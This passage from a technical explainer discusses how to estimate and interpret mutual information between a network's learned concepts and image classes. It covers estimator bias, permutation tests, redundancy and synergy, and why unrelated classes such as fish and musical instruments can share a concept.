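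The formula fails much worse when most combinations occur only once. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) treats the whole on-or-off pattern of a small network's neurons as a single variable. When there were more than 0.3 distinct patterns per data point, subtracting the bias gave an average of −1.15 bits, even though mutual information can't be negative. Three other corrections avoided negative values, but when nearly every data point had its own pattern, they barely changed the inflated estimates.

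One-versus-rest scores largely avoid the problem. With two activation values and two possible answers, the bias is 1 / (2N ln 2), or 0.000014 bits. The highest of the random concept's 1,000 scores would typically be about 0.00016 bits. The perfect detector's score for its own class is 0.0114 bits, roughly 70 times as high.

### Frequency and normalisation

The perfect detector's low score is correct, because a concept's score cannot exceed its entropy. For an on-or-off concept, that entropy depends only on how often the concept is active. The limit is 1 bit for a concept active on half of all images, 0.081 bits at 1%, and 0.0114 bits at 0.1%. A ranking by raw multi-class score therefore favours common concepts, even when rarer ones match their classes more closely.

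Normalised mutual information divides the score by an entropy, so that 1 is the maximum. There are several versions, and they can produce different rankings. Consider three concepts on ImageNet:

- A is active on every image in one class and nowhere else.
- B is active on 90% of the images in 20 classes and nowhere else.
- C is active on 80% of the images in 100 classes and 5% of the images in the other 900.

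| Multi-class score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, in bits | 0.011 | 0.121 | 0.214 | C, B, A |
| Divided by class entropy | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.021 | C, B, A |
| Divided by the square root of concept entropy × class entropy | 0.034 | 0.106 | 0.092 | B, C, A |
| Divided by concept entropy | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.39 | A, B, C |

Dividing the mutual information by the class entropy can't change the order, since that entropy is 9.97 bits for every concept. Dividing by the concept's entropy reverses the list, because it gives high scores to concepts that the class predicts almost perfectly, however rare they are.

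Dividing by entropy also makes chance associations look strong. The concept active on 50 random images has a raw score of 0.0044 bits and an entropy of 0.0114 bits, so its normalised score is 0.38, almost the same as C's. A latent active on a single image always gets 0.59. Analysts who normalise this way should first subtract the shuffled average and leave out latents active on very few images.

For one-versus-rest scores, the choice of normalisation directly affects the search for shared concepts. A concept active on every image in its classes, and nowhere else, would have these scores for each class:

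| Classes with the concept | One-versus-rest score (bits) | Divided by concept entropy | Divided by the entropy of "is it this class?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0114 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.0094 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Dividing by the concept's entropy penalises a concept heavily for being shared. Dividing by the entropy of the yes-or-no question is better for finding shared concepts, and it also corrects for differences in class size.

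### Eight million comparisons

A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents and a dataset with 1,000 classes give about 8.2 million one-versus-rest scores. Even if no latent were related to any class, some scores would be high by chance.

The expected number follows from a result known as Wilks' theorem. As Bâ explains, if the concept and the class are independent, then 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. A one-versus-rest score has one degree of freedom. With 50,000 images, this gives the following thresholds:

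| Threshold (bits) | Chance that an unrelated pair exceeds it | False positives expected in 8.2 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000055 | 1 in 20 | 409,600 |
| 0.00016 | 1 in 1,000 | 8,192 |
| 0.00049 | 1 in 164 million | 0.05 |

The usual 5% significance level would produce many false positives in the table, so the last row applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

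Even this strict threshold is only about 4% of the maximum score. A latent active on 195 images would pass it if just 7 of them belonged to the same class. That would be very unlikely by chance, since the expected number is 0.2, but the latent would still be inactive on 43 of the class's 50 images. An analyst should therefore call a concept shared only if it is also active on a reasonable proportion of each class.

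The chi-square distribution is unreliable when the expected counts are this small. A permutation test estimates the effect of chance from the data instead.

### The permutation test in ConceptTracer

A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and records the resulting scores. Shuffling breaks any link between concepts and classes but preserves how often each concept is active and how large each class is. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) built an interactive tool around such a test to compare every neuron in a network with a set of yes-or-no labels. They tried it on TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using emergency department records, with patients' diagnoses, such as heart failure, as the labels. The neurons correspond to concepts and the diagnoses to classes.

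The tool calculates two measures for neuron i and diagnosis j:

saliency(i, j) = normalised mutual information between the neuron's activation and the diagnosis

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / (sum of the neuron's saliencies for all diagnoses)

Saliency measures how strongly a neuron is associated with a diagnosis, and selectivity measures what share of the neuron's total saliency belongs to that diagnosis. Knauer and colleagues do not specify which normalisation they use.

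The test works as follows:

1. Calculate both measures for every pair of neuron and diagnosis.
2. Shuffle the records, so that each patient's activations are matched with another patient's full set of diagnoses. Diagnoses that often occur together still do.
3. Recalculate the measures and record the highest value of each across all pairs.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value of a real score is the share of shuffles in which the highest value was at least as large.

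Comparing each score with the highest shuffled value, called the max-statistic correction, controls the probability of getting any false positives in the table. Knauer and colleagues then use a Bonferroni correction to combine the p-values for saliency and selectivity. By default, the tool shows only pairs with a combined p-value below 0.05.

The max-statistic correction also saves a lot of computation. Testing each of 8.2 million pairs separately with a Bonferroni correction would mean measuring p-values as small as 1 in 164 million, which takes at least that many shuffles. With the max-statistic correction, 1,000 shuffles are enough to measure a p-value of 0.05 fairly well. However, a few rare concepts can make the test too strict. If the score is divided by the concept's entropy, a latent active on one image scores 0.59 in every shuffle. The highest shuffled value is then never below 0.59,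 so no concept with a lower score can pass. Knauer and colleagues avoided a similar problem with rare labels by removing diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases.

A study of TabPFN examined 192 neurons in each of 24 layers and tested 660 diagnostic codes at three levels of detail. Less than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective. This shows how few associations can pass a strict test, but not what proportion to expect in an image classifier.

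Like the class selectivity index, ConceptTracer's selectivity measure penalises shared concepts. In the earlier example with ten classes, the concept active on 80% of fish images and 80% of instrument images has a selectivity of 0.35 for each class. If it were active on only 5% of instrument images, its selectivity for fish would be 0.82. Selectivity also depends on how many labels the analyst includes. In ConceptTracer, the broad diagnostic categories had higher selectivity than the detailed ones because there were only 24 of them. An analyst looking for shared concepts could use the same permutation test with saliency alone.

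### Associations that a permutation test can't explain

An association that passes a permutation test is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still have an uninteresting cause. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, with 1,024 latents from a network that analyses signals from a neutrino detector. They searched for promising latents in one part of the data and tested them in another. Using separate data matters because the highest of many scores is usually partly luck, so it tends to fall when measured again on new data.

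They also compared events that were similar in other respects, such as brightness and the number of light pulses. One latent distinguished bright events with clean signals from dim, noisy ones with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After matching, the score fell to 0.79. Many weaker candidates failed the checks. For photographs, an analyst could match images by background or brightness to see whether a concept is still associated with a class.

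A strong association can appear in a network that has not learned the classes. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* describes networks trained on shuffled labels for an artificial dataset. The wider network predicted the true class only 15.9% of the time, but its activation patterns still had an estimated 2.43 bits of information about the true class, out of a maximum of 2.64. The same design trained on correct labels had 2.54 bits. Points from the same class lay close together in the input, so any sufficiently fine division of the input could separate the classes. An analyst could score a network trained on shuffled labels to see how much of an association comes from the images themselves, whereas shuffling the labels after training only measures chance.

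### Formal limits on large estimates

There are also limits on how much mutual information anyone can establish from a sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that report a lower bound and guarantee that it is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. They prove that, with N samples and N at least 50, the reported bound will be no higher than

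2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. For 50,000 images, this is 26.6 nats, or about 38 bits. Raising the limit by a fixed amount requires multiplying the number of samples, so guaranteeing hundreds of bits is not feasible.

The proof relies on values too rare to appear twice. If every value in a sample of 50,000 is different, we can't tell from the data whether the variable has several billion possible values or vastly more. A method that guarantees its answer for every distribution therefore has to allow for the smaller number. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the method can't guarantee more information than that number allows.

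This limit hardly affects a single on-or-off concept, which carries at most 1 bit. An ImageNet class label has only about 10 bits of entropy. The analyst also knows all the possible values in advance, and McAllester and Stratos mention that assuming a small number of possible values avoids their result. The limit matters more for claims about how much information a whole layer contains about the image, which could be hundreds of bits.

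An estimate below 38 bits can still be inaccurate. Holmes and Nemenman (2019) note in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* that no estimator works well for every distribution of real-valued data. For concepts without a cut-off, it therefore makes sense to check that the score stays similar as the number of images changes.

### Intervals and stable ranks

A published ranking should include confidence intervals, but Paninski warns that standard ones drastically underestimate the error in estimates of entropy and information, because these estimates can vary little from sample to sample and still have a large bias. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, estimates varied across networks trained from different random starting points by 0.148 bits when there were few activation patterns per data point. They varied by only 0.025 bits when there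 were many, but were more biased.

The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing images with replacement, inflates multi-class scores in particular, because the new samples retain chance patterns from the original sample and add more. For the concept that is active at random on 20% of ImageNet images, the true score is 0 and the plug-in estimate is about 0.0144 bits. The average bootstrap score would be about 0.029 bits, and 95% of the scores would fall between roughly 0.027 and 0.031, an interval that contains neither the true score nor the original estimate.

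One-versus-rest scores have much less bias, so the bootstrap suits them better. It should draw as many images from each class as the original dataset contains. An interval for how often the concept is active in each class is also useful because it is easier to interpret. For example, if a concept is active on 40 of a class's 50 images, a 95% interval for the true frequency is about 67% to 89%. Two concepts with observed frequencies of 80% and 74% could easily swap ranks with a different set of photographs.

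To measure how stable the ranking is, the analyst can rebuild it for each resample and report how often each pair of classes stays in, say, the top 100. The ranking needs to use either one-versus-rest scores or scores with the shuffled average subtracted. Otherwise the random concept would rank above the perfect detector in almost every resample, and the wrong order would look reliable.

The concepts can also vary between training runs, and resampling the images does not measure this. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. All four had a latent for bright, clean events, and it passed the same validation checks in three of them. A latent for events made up mostly of incompletely recorded pulses passed in only one. A pair of classes that shares a concept in only one of several autoencoders therefore deserves less confidence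 than a pair that shares one in all of them, even if its score is higher.

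## Information carried by several concepts together

A network combines many concepts to choose a class, but the scores so far treat each concept separately. Their sum can be higher than the information the concepts carry together, because several concepts may provide the same information. It can also be lower, because some information only appears when the concepts are combined.

### Scores that do not add up

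Suppose each image shows two handwritten digits, and the class is whether their sum is odd or even. One concept is active when the left digit is odd, and another when the right digit is odd. Each digit is odd half the time. If we know only one of the digits, the sum is still equally likely to be odd or even, so each concept alone carries 0 bits about the class. Together they determine the class, which is 1 bit, because the sum is odd when exactly one of the two concepts is active. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. A ranking by single-concept scores would put both concepts at the bottom, alongside random noise.

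Duplicate concepts, by contrast, carry less information together than the sum of their scores. The stripes concept from the zebra and horse example scored 0.278 bits. If a sparse autoencoder had two identical stripes latents, their scores would sum to 0.556 bits, but together they would carry only 0.278 bits.

Conditional mutual information measures what a second concept adds once the first is known:

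I(C₂; Y | C₁) = H(Y | C₁) − H(Y | C₁, C₂)

The information in both concepts is then

I(C₁, C₂; Y) = I(C₁; Y) + I(C₂; Y | C₁)

For the two digits, this is 0 + 1 bits. For the two stripes latents, it is 0.278 + 0.

Shared concepts are often more informative when combined with others. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a shape concept is active on every image of fish and instruments and on nothing else. An animal concept is active on five classes, including fish but not instruments. The one-versus-rest scores for fish are 0.269 bits for the shape concept and 0.108 bits for the animal concept, a total of 0.377. Together the two concepts carry 0.469 bits and identify fish exactly, because the animal concept separates fish from instruments, the only other class on which the shape concept is active.

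### Redundancy and synergy

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) divides the information that two variables carry about a third into parts. Redundancy, R, is information that either variable provides alone. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, comes from only one of them. Synergy, S, is available only from the combination. For two concepts and a class,

I(C₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(C₂; Y) = R + U₂

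I(C₁, C₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The two stripes latents have 0.278 bits of redundancy and nothing else. The two digit concepts have 1 bit of synergy and nothing else.

In general, though, there are three equations and four unknowns, so the mutual information does not determine the parts. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives R − S, which *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) calls the co-information. It is zero both when there is no redundancy or synergy and when there are equal amounts of each.

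For example, suppose each image shows two digits on a light or dark background, and there are four classes, one for each combination of background and odd or even sum. In one network, the first concept has four activation levels that show the background and whether the left digit is odd. The second shows the background and whether the right digit is odd. In another network, one concept shows only the background and the other shows only whether the sum is odd. In both networks, each concept carries 1 bit of information about the class and the pair carries 2. But the first pair has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while the second has neither.

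*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that defining any one of the parts is enough to calculate the others, but the analyst has to choose that definition. The choice affects the results. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) compared two ways of dividing the same total information in a network that classifies handwritten digits, and one attributed more of it to single neurons than the other.

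It is also difficult to calculate the separate parts for large groups. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used a measure called O-information, which gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. If Z is a set of n variables, here some neurons and the class label,

Ω(Z) = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [ H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ) ]

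A positive result means redundancy dominates, and a negative result means synergy dominates. The two digit concepts and their class give −1 bit. Two concepts that each exactly match an evenly split yes-or-no class give +1 bit.

Clauw and colleagues trained 20 small networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, on handwritten digits. Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy dominated the last. They then retrained only selected neurons in each network. Accuracy fell least when they retrained the most synergistic groups, while retraining the neurons with the highest individual mutual information worked about as well as retraining neurons picked at random. This is fairly direct evidence that the neurons with the best individual scores don't make the best set, at least in these small networks.

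However, the estimates came from a method that rescales each variable and then treats them all as jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution contains only pairwise correlations, so the method would miss an exclusive-or pattern completely, though it can detect other kinds of synergy, such as a value that depends on the difference between two activations. The results might therefore understate the amount of synergy. Redundancy also matters for ablation, because a copy can make up for a concept that the analyst removes.

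### Choosing concepts one at a time

Information pursuit builds a set of concepts by scoring each new one given those already chosen. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) credits Geman and Jedynak with introducing the algorithm in 1996. In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) used it to build classifiers whose predictions people can follow through a series of yes-or-no queries about an image, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. Users define the queries, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that neurons could also provide them, with concept activations as the answers.

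If q(X) is the answer to query q for image X, the steps, as *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) sets them out, are:

1. Choose the query with the highest I(q(X); Y).
2. Get the answer for the image being classified.
3. Choose the query with the highest I(q(X); Y | answers so far), and repeat.
4. Stop when the entropy of the class given the answers falls below a threshold, or after a fixed number of queries.

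Every candidate query starts from the same uncertainty, so the most informative query is the one that leaves the least uncertainty (*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, 2025).

In the example with ten classes, the animal concept comes first because its multi-class score is 1 bit, while the shape concept's is 0.722. The animal concept is active for a fish image, which leaves five classes. The shape concept scores 0.722 bits among those five, and its activation identifies the image as a fish. For a violin, the animal concept is inactive and the shape concept is active, which identifies an instrument. If the network also had a copy of the shape concept, the copy would score zero after the second step and never appear in the list, so an analyst looking for shared concepts would find only one of the two.

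Information pursuit is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best next query without planning ahead, so it handles synergy poorly. In the example with two digits, both concepts score zero at first. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes a version that stops when the highest available score falls below a threshold, and this version would stop before the first query. The entropy rule would continue, because the class is still uncertain, but it might try several useless queries before choosing one of the digit concepts. The other digit concept would then score 1 bit.

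Estimating the scores is also hard. If ten answers each split the remaining images in half, only about 49 of 50,000 images would match all ten. Counting over whole patterns is no better, because for ten on-or-off concepts and 1,000 classes, the bias formula for the plug-in estimate gives a bias of 14.7 bits, more than the class label's entropy of about 10 bits.

Earlier work avoided this by assuming that the answers are independent within each class. Redundant concepts then count as extra evidence. In the zebra example, an image with active stripes has an 80% chance of being a zebra. Under this assumption, a second copy of the stripes concept would raise the estimate to 94%, even though it adds no new information.

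Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead trained a generative network to learn how answers and labels occur together, then drew samples from it to estimate each score, which allows long sequences of queries. On one dataset of news texts, the method needed about 199 queries on average to identify the topic. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* describes this approach as computationally prohibitive for high-dimensional data such as images. The later variational version avoids the generative model by training a network to choose queries directly.

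### Predicting a network's clusters

Information pursuit scores concepts for one image at a time. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) instead gives a single score to a network's features as a whole. It compares the features with roughly 2,300 attributes, of which 1,000 are the ImageNet class labels and the rest cover objects, scenes, materials, textures and a few other properties. The paper calls these attributes concepts, but they are labels that people or other classifiers assign to the images, not features inside the network under study.

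The procedure is:

1. Record the network's feature vector for each image.
2. Group the vectors into K clusters using K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre.
3. Train a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its attributes.
4. Measure the model's cross-entropy on images it did not see in training.

The result is a lower bound on the mutual information between clusters and attributes:

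information ≥ H(cluster) − cross-entropy

As in Qin and colleagues' estimate, a worse predictor gives a lower value. A low score can therefore mean either that the clusters are only weakly related to the attributes or that a linear model can't express the relationship. For example, a linear model could not separate a cluster of red squares and blue circles from a cluster of blue squares and red circles, because telling them apart is another exclusive-or problem.

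Ordinary probing works in the other direction, predicting attributes from features. Laina and colleagues illustrate the difference with four clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. In one arrangement, no straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour is right only 50% of the time. Reverse probing still predicts every cluster from colour and shape. A network can therefore represent "red square" without a separate direction for "red".

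The number of clusters, K, limits how much information the score can include. With one cluster, the score is zero. As K increases, the clusters preserve more detail from the features, so the information rises. If every image had its own cluster, the clusters would contain all the information in the attributes, whatever the network had learned. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same K. Laina and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for ImageNet and found that the ranking of networks stayed mostly the same with up to 3,000.

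The tested networks dated from around 2018 to 2021 and had learned without class labels. On a normalised scale from 0 to 100, MoCo-v1 scored 55.9 and its successor MoCo-v3 scored 71.5, compared with 83.2 for a network of the same design trained on labels. The individual clusters are more useful than these scores for finding shared features. Two clusters, for example, both contained French horns, and the attributes that distinguished them were "person" and related ones such as "human hand". People also appear in photographs of other instruments, so a feature for people could connect several classes. The overall score would not show this, so the analyst would have to look at the clusters or the linear model's weights.

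In a side experiment, Laina and colleagues replaced the clusters with the ImageNet class labels. A linear model predicted the correct class from the other attributes 46.8% of the time, where chance is 0.1%. If the classes are equally common, Fano's inequality implies that these attributes together carry at least 3.7 bits about the class, more than any three binary attributes could. However, some of the object attributes overlap with ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell significantly without them. The experiment also doesn't use the features of the networks under study, so it measures how well the attributes describe the classes, not which features a network has learned.

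### Information during training

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used mutual information to follow a whole set of concepts during training. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model, or LCBM, learns its own concepts. As training progresses, they estimate two quantities:

I(C; X) = information between all the concepts and the image

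I(C; Y) = information between all the concepts and the class label

In most of the other concept-based models tested, including the one by Wang and colleagues, the concepts gained information about the class during training, so I(C; Y) rose, but lost other details of the image, so I(C; X) fell. Both increased in LCBM, which also reconstructed images more accurately than the other models that attempt reconstruction. The more accurate reconstruction supports the claim that LCBM's concepts preserve more of the image.

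An LCBM concept contains more than one number, which complicates the comparison. Each concept is either on or off, but it also has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that can describe details such as a vehicle's colour and size. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LCBM used 30 concepts and classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 43.1% for the next-best concept-based model and 57.6% for an ordinary network. Thirty on-or-off values can carry at most 30 bits, but 30 embeddings contain 3,840 numbers. Larger embeddings improved accuracy up to a point, so the embeddings probably provide some information that the on-or-off values don't.

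De Santis and colleagues do not name the estimator they used for mutual information. This matters especially for I(C; X), which could be very large and is hard to measure from a limited number of images. The direction of the curves is probably more reliable than their exact height.

The embedding also affects what it means for classes to share a concept. LCBM calculates each concept's weight from its embedding, so the same concept can support a class in one image and count against it in another. In one example, a concept associated with trucks was active on a photograph of a turtle and lowered the score for "turtle". De Santis and colleagues found this by examining the explanation for that image. I(C; Y) would not have revealed it, but a single image can't show how often the concept is active on turtles.

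### Removing descriptions from CLIP's predictions

In LCBM, how the score changes during training matters more than any single value. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, make a similar argument about how a score changes as the analyst removes concepts. They studied CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest match.

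Sammani and Deligiannis start with a bank of 4,229 short descriptions for ImageNet, such as "a long snout". They divide the important regions of an image into parts and match each part to a description. They also find the descriptions closest to the text for the predicted class. This gives one list from each encoder, and they calculate a mutual information score between the two lists. They then remove the image descriptions one at a time, starting with the most important, and recalculate the score after each removal. The area under the resulting curve is high if the score falls slowly, which they interpret as stronger shared knowledge between the encoders.

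The initial score and the area can rank classes differently. The class "siamang", a kind of gibbon, started with a higher score than "sock", but its score fell faster, so its area was smaller (1.82 versus 2.10). Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that agreement between CLIP's encoders is more robust for general properties such as patterns than for the body of a rare animal. In slides on the work, they argue that concepts are entangled, so it makes sense to consider them only as a whole or in relation to each other.

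They also compared 13 versions of CLIP. Within a family of similar networks, the area followed accuracy more closely than the initial score did. For example, one network had a lower initial score than another (7.68 versus 7.79) but a larger area (3.99 versus 3.93) and higher accuracy (73.4% versus 68.9%). The relationship between area and accuracy did not hold between families. A ConvNeXt network with 71.2% accuracy had a slightly smaller area than a ResNet with 58.4%.

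The paper's formula for the score adds the entropies of the two lists and subtracts their joint entropy, but it calculates the joint entropy only from descriptions that appear in both. If the lists have 8 and 16 descriptions and 4 in common, the score is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 bits. With only one in common, it rises to 7 bits, so lists that agree less get a higher score. True mutual information could not exceed 3 bits, the entropy of the shorter list. The last line of the derivation has a plus sign instead of a minus, which would reverse the effect of agreement but make the total even larger. The published values are therefore not ordinary mutual information, though the general point that a score can hide how much depends on a few concepts is still reasonable.

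Another difficulty is that the bank includes near-synonyms, such as "a pointed muzzle" and "a pointy snout", so removing one may leave much of its meaning in the list. Sammani and Deligiannis argue that redundancy can't explain a slow fall in the curve because every description in the bank is different, but differently worded descriptions can still overlap in meaning. Removing a description also doesn't change CLIP, so the curve does not show whether CLIP relies on the corresponding feature.

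### Why a total cannot identify a shared concept

None of these designs can identify, by itself, a concept shared by two named classes. For example, one network might have ten concepts, each active on exactly one of ten classes, so that none is shared. Another might have four concepts that encode each class as a binary number, with every concept active on at least two classes. Both sets identify the class perfectly, so both carry 3.32 bits. The total is the same because mutual information depends on which classes the concepts distinguish together, not on what each one contributes.

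The designs also compare different things:

| Design | What it measures | What is missing for a named pair |
|---|---|---|
| O-information (Clauw and colleagues) | Balance of redundancy and synergy in a group of neurons and the class label | Which classes activate each neuron |
| Information pursuit (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) | What the next answer adds for one image | How often each concept is active across two classes, and any redundant concepts |
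| Reverse probing (Laina and colleagues) | How well outside attributes predict clusters of features | Individual features, and a link from clusters to pairs of classes |
| LCBM (De Santis and colleagues) | Information in all the concepts about the image and class | The contribution of each concept to each class |
| CLIP study (Sammani and Deligiannis) | Overlap between descriptions of an image and its predicted class | A comparison with a second class |

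To find a shared concept, the analyst still needs one-versus-rest scores and activation frequencies for each class. If two latents both turn out to connect fish and instruments, conditional mutual information then measures how much the second adds about the class once the first is known. If it adds nothing, the two are redundant as evidence about the class, and counting them as separate links would exaggerate the connection. Even so, they might respond to different parts of the image that always occur together.

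On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a second on-or-off concept that is common but unrelated to the class would still appear to add about 0.029 bits to the multi-class score by chance. The analyst can estimate this baseline by shuffling the second concept's activations among the images where the first is active, and separately among those where it is inactive. This preserves the relationship between the two concepts but removes any further connection between the second and the class.

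## What it means when unrelated classes share a concept

If a concept has a high one-versus-rest score and a lift above 1 for both fish and musical instruments, it is common in both classes. The scores can't show why, because they are computed only from counts of images, not from what the images look like.

### The same score for every pair

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) ran into this limit while testing how well software learns invented words for groups of photographs. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten equally common classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Some of the words covered two classes. Vera first tried using normalised mutual information to check whether a pair of classes behaved like a natural category.

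Let B be 1 if an image belongs to either class in the pair and 0 otherwise. Two of the ten classes contain 20% of the images, so

H(B) = h(0.2) = 0.722 bits

The class label Y determines B completely, so no uncertainty about B remains once Y is known, and I(B; Y) is also 0.722 bits. The entropy of the label is log₂ 10, or 3.322 bits. Vera divided the mutual information by the average of the two entropies:

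2 × 0.722 / (0.722 + 3.322) = 0.357

This calculation doesn't depend on which two classes are chosen. All 45 pairs score 0.357, so Vera dropped the measure. The score does change with the number of classes in the group, and would be 0.247 for one class and 0.463 for five.

Vera's B describes the labels rather than a feature inside a network, but the same reasoning applies to concepts. A concept that is active on every image in two of ten classes and no others has a one-versus-rest score of 0.269 bits and a lift of 5 for each of the two. These values are the same whether the classes are related, like cats and dogs, or unrelated, like frogs and trucks.

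Class pairs with identical scores can still differ greatly in how a network represents them. Vera averaged the activations of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, over each class and measured the distance between the averages. A simple learner was then given five examples of each of three words and chose one of the words for each new image, where chance accuracy is 33%. Its accuracy was 94.3% when each word stood for one class. When each word covered two classes, accuracy was 84.7% for nearby pairs, 65.4% for pairs at a medium distance and 53.0% for distant pairs.

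In a second experiment, WordNet distance, which can be used to find unrelated classes, had a correlation of only 0.155 with the distance between average activations across the 4,950 pairs of classes in CIFAR-100. About 46% of the pairs that were far apart in WordNet were visually closer than the median pair. In a sample of 100 pairs, the learner's accuracy was about 88% for visually close pairs and 82% for distant ones, and WordNet distance made no significant difference to accuracy.

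Many pairs of classes that are unrelated in WordNet may share a concept because they look alike. Comparing the classes' average activations is a quick first check. If the averages are far apart but the classes share one strong concept, a specific cue is a more likely explanation than overall resemblance.

### Shared parts and textures

The simplest explanation is that both classes have the same visible part or texture, as zebras and tigers both have stripes. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) found several such concepts in a network that sorts photographs into 50 kinds of animal. They looked for directions in one layer that together preserve enough information to classify the images. They started with 70 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 53.

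Their first measure is the completeness of a set of concepts:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

ConceptSHAP scores a concept by the weighted average of how much it adds to completeness when it joins each possible set of the other concepts. Restricting the calculation to images of one class shows which concepts matter most for that class.

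A concept for oval heads with large, round, black eyes mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another, for more rectangular heads, mattered for bobcats, lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas. The names come from looking at the image patches closest to each concept's direction, so they are less certain than the scores, and "rectangular head" only loosely describes what a leopard and a gorilla share.

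A high ConceptSHAP score also does not establish that the vision network uses the concept. To calculate accuracy from the concepts alone, Yeh and colleagues trained a small extra network that turns concept activations back into the layer's original activations. A high score means that this extra network can use the concept well.

In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) trained an ImageNet classifier and 100 concepts at the same time. Tigers, cheetahs and several kinds of cat shared one concept, and the images that activated it most showed their faces. A face is a plausible shared part, but these classes are closely related, so Flovik's tower feature, which connects churches and petrol pumps, is a better example of unrelated classes sharing a concept.

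An analyst can test whether a concept represents a shared part by cutting the object out of its background. A concept for a part should stay active when only the object is visible, and become inactive when something covers that part.

### Shared settings and companion objects

A concept may instead respond to the object's surroundings. Yeh and colleagues also found a grass concept that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which all appear on grassland.

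Companion objects can connect classes that have much less in common. The tench is a freshwater fish that people often hold up for the camera. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method for changing an image by a limited amount to make a classifier more confident in a chosen class. When the chosen class was "tench", some of the changed images gained human fingers or faces. When it was "white shark", some gained the bars of a cage, because many training photographs of white sharks show the cages that protect divers.

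Hands are also common in photographs of musical instruments, including French horns, which appear in the clusters that Laina and colleagues studied. A concept for hands could therefore connect a fish with a brass instrument, even though hands are not part of either one.

The same concept can also be part of one class and merely appear alongside another. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that the ImageNet classes "fireboat" and "fountain" share a feature for jets of water. A jet of water is arguably part of a fountain, but fireboats don't always spray water.

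To tell whether a concept is part of an object or only appears alongside it, an analyst needs photographs that show the concept without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* uses such photographs for 100 ImageNet classes, including pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds. For the features it illustrates, four classifiers assigned all ten example images to the associated class, even though the object was missing. The search for these features used only one of the four networks, but they also affected the other three, so the paper attributes them mainly to the choice of training images and not to a fault in how one network learned.

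### Target, context and bias concepts

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, automate part of this sorting. They divide the concepts that occur with a class into three types:

- Target concepts are needed to recognise the class, such as the shell of a sea turtle.
- Context concepts occur with the class but are not needed, such as sand or water.
- Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtle photographs show a beach and only 15% are underwater, so "beach" is a bias concept for that class.

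The method trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder. To decide whether a concept is a target, Choi and Lim use the patches where its latent is active as a mask. They then compare each image with the class name using CLIP's similarity score:

necessity = similarity for the full image / similarity with the concept's region hidden

sufficiency = similarity with only the concept's region visible / similarity for the full image

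Each ratio is averaged over images of the class. The alignment score is the mean of necessity and sufficiency, and concepts that score above a threshold for the class count as targets.

In one photograph of a freight car, hiding the region for "freight train" lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, while showing only that region raised it to 0.27. Necessity is therefore 1.25, sufficiency is 1.08, and their mean is about 1.17. Hiding the railway tracks or the graffiti on the car made almost no difference, so these are context concepts.

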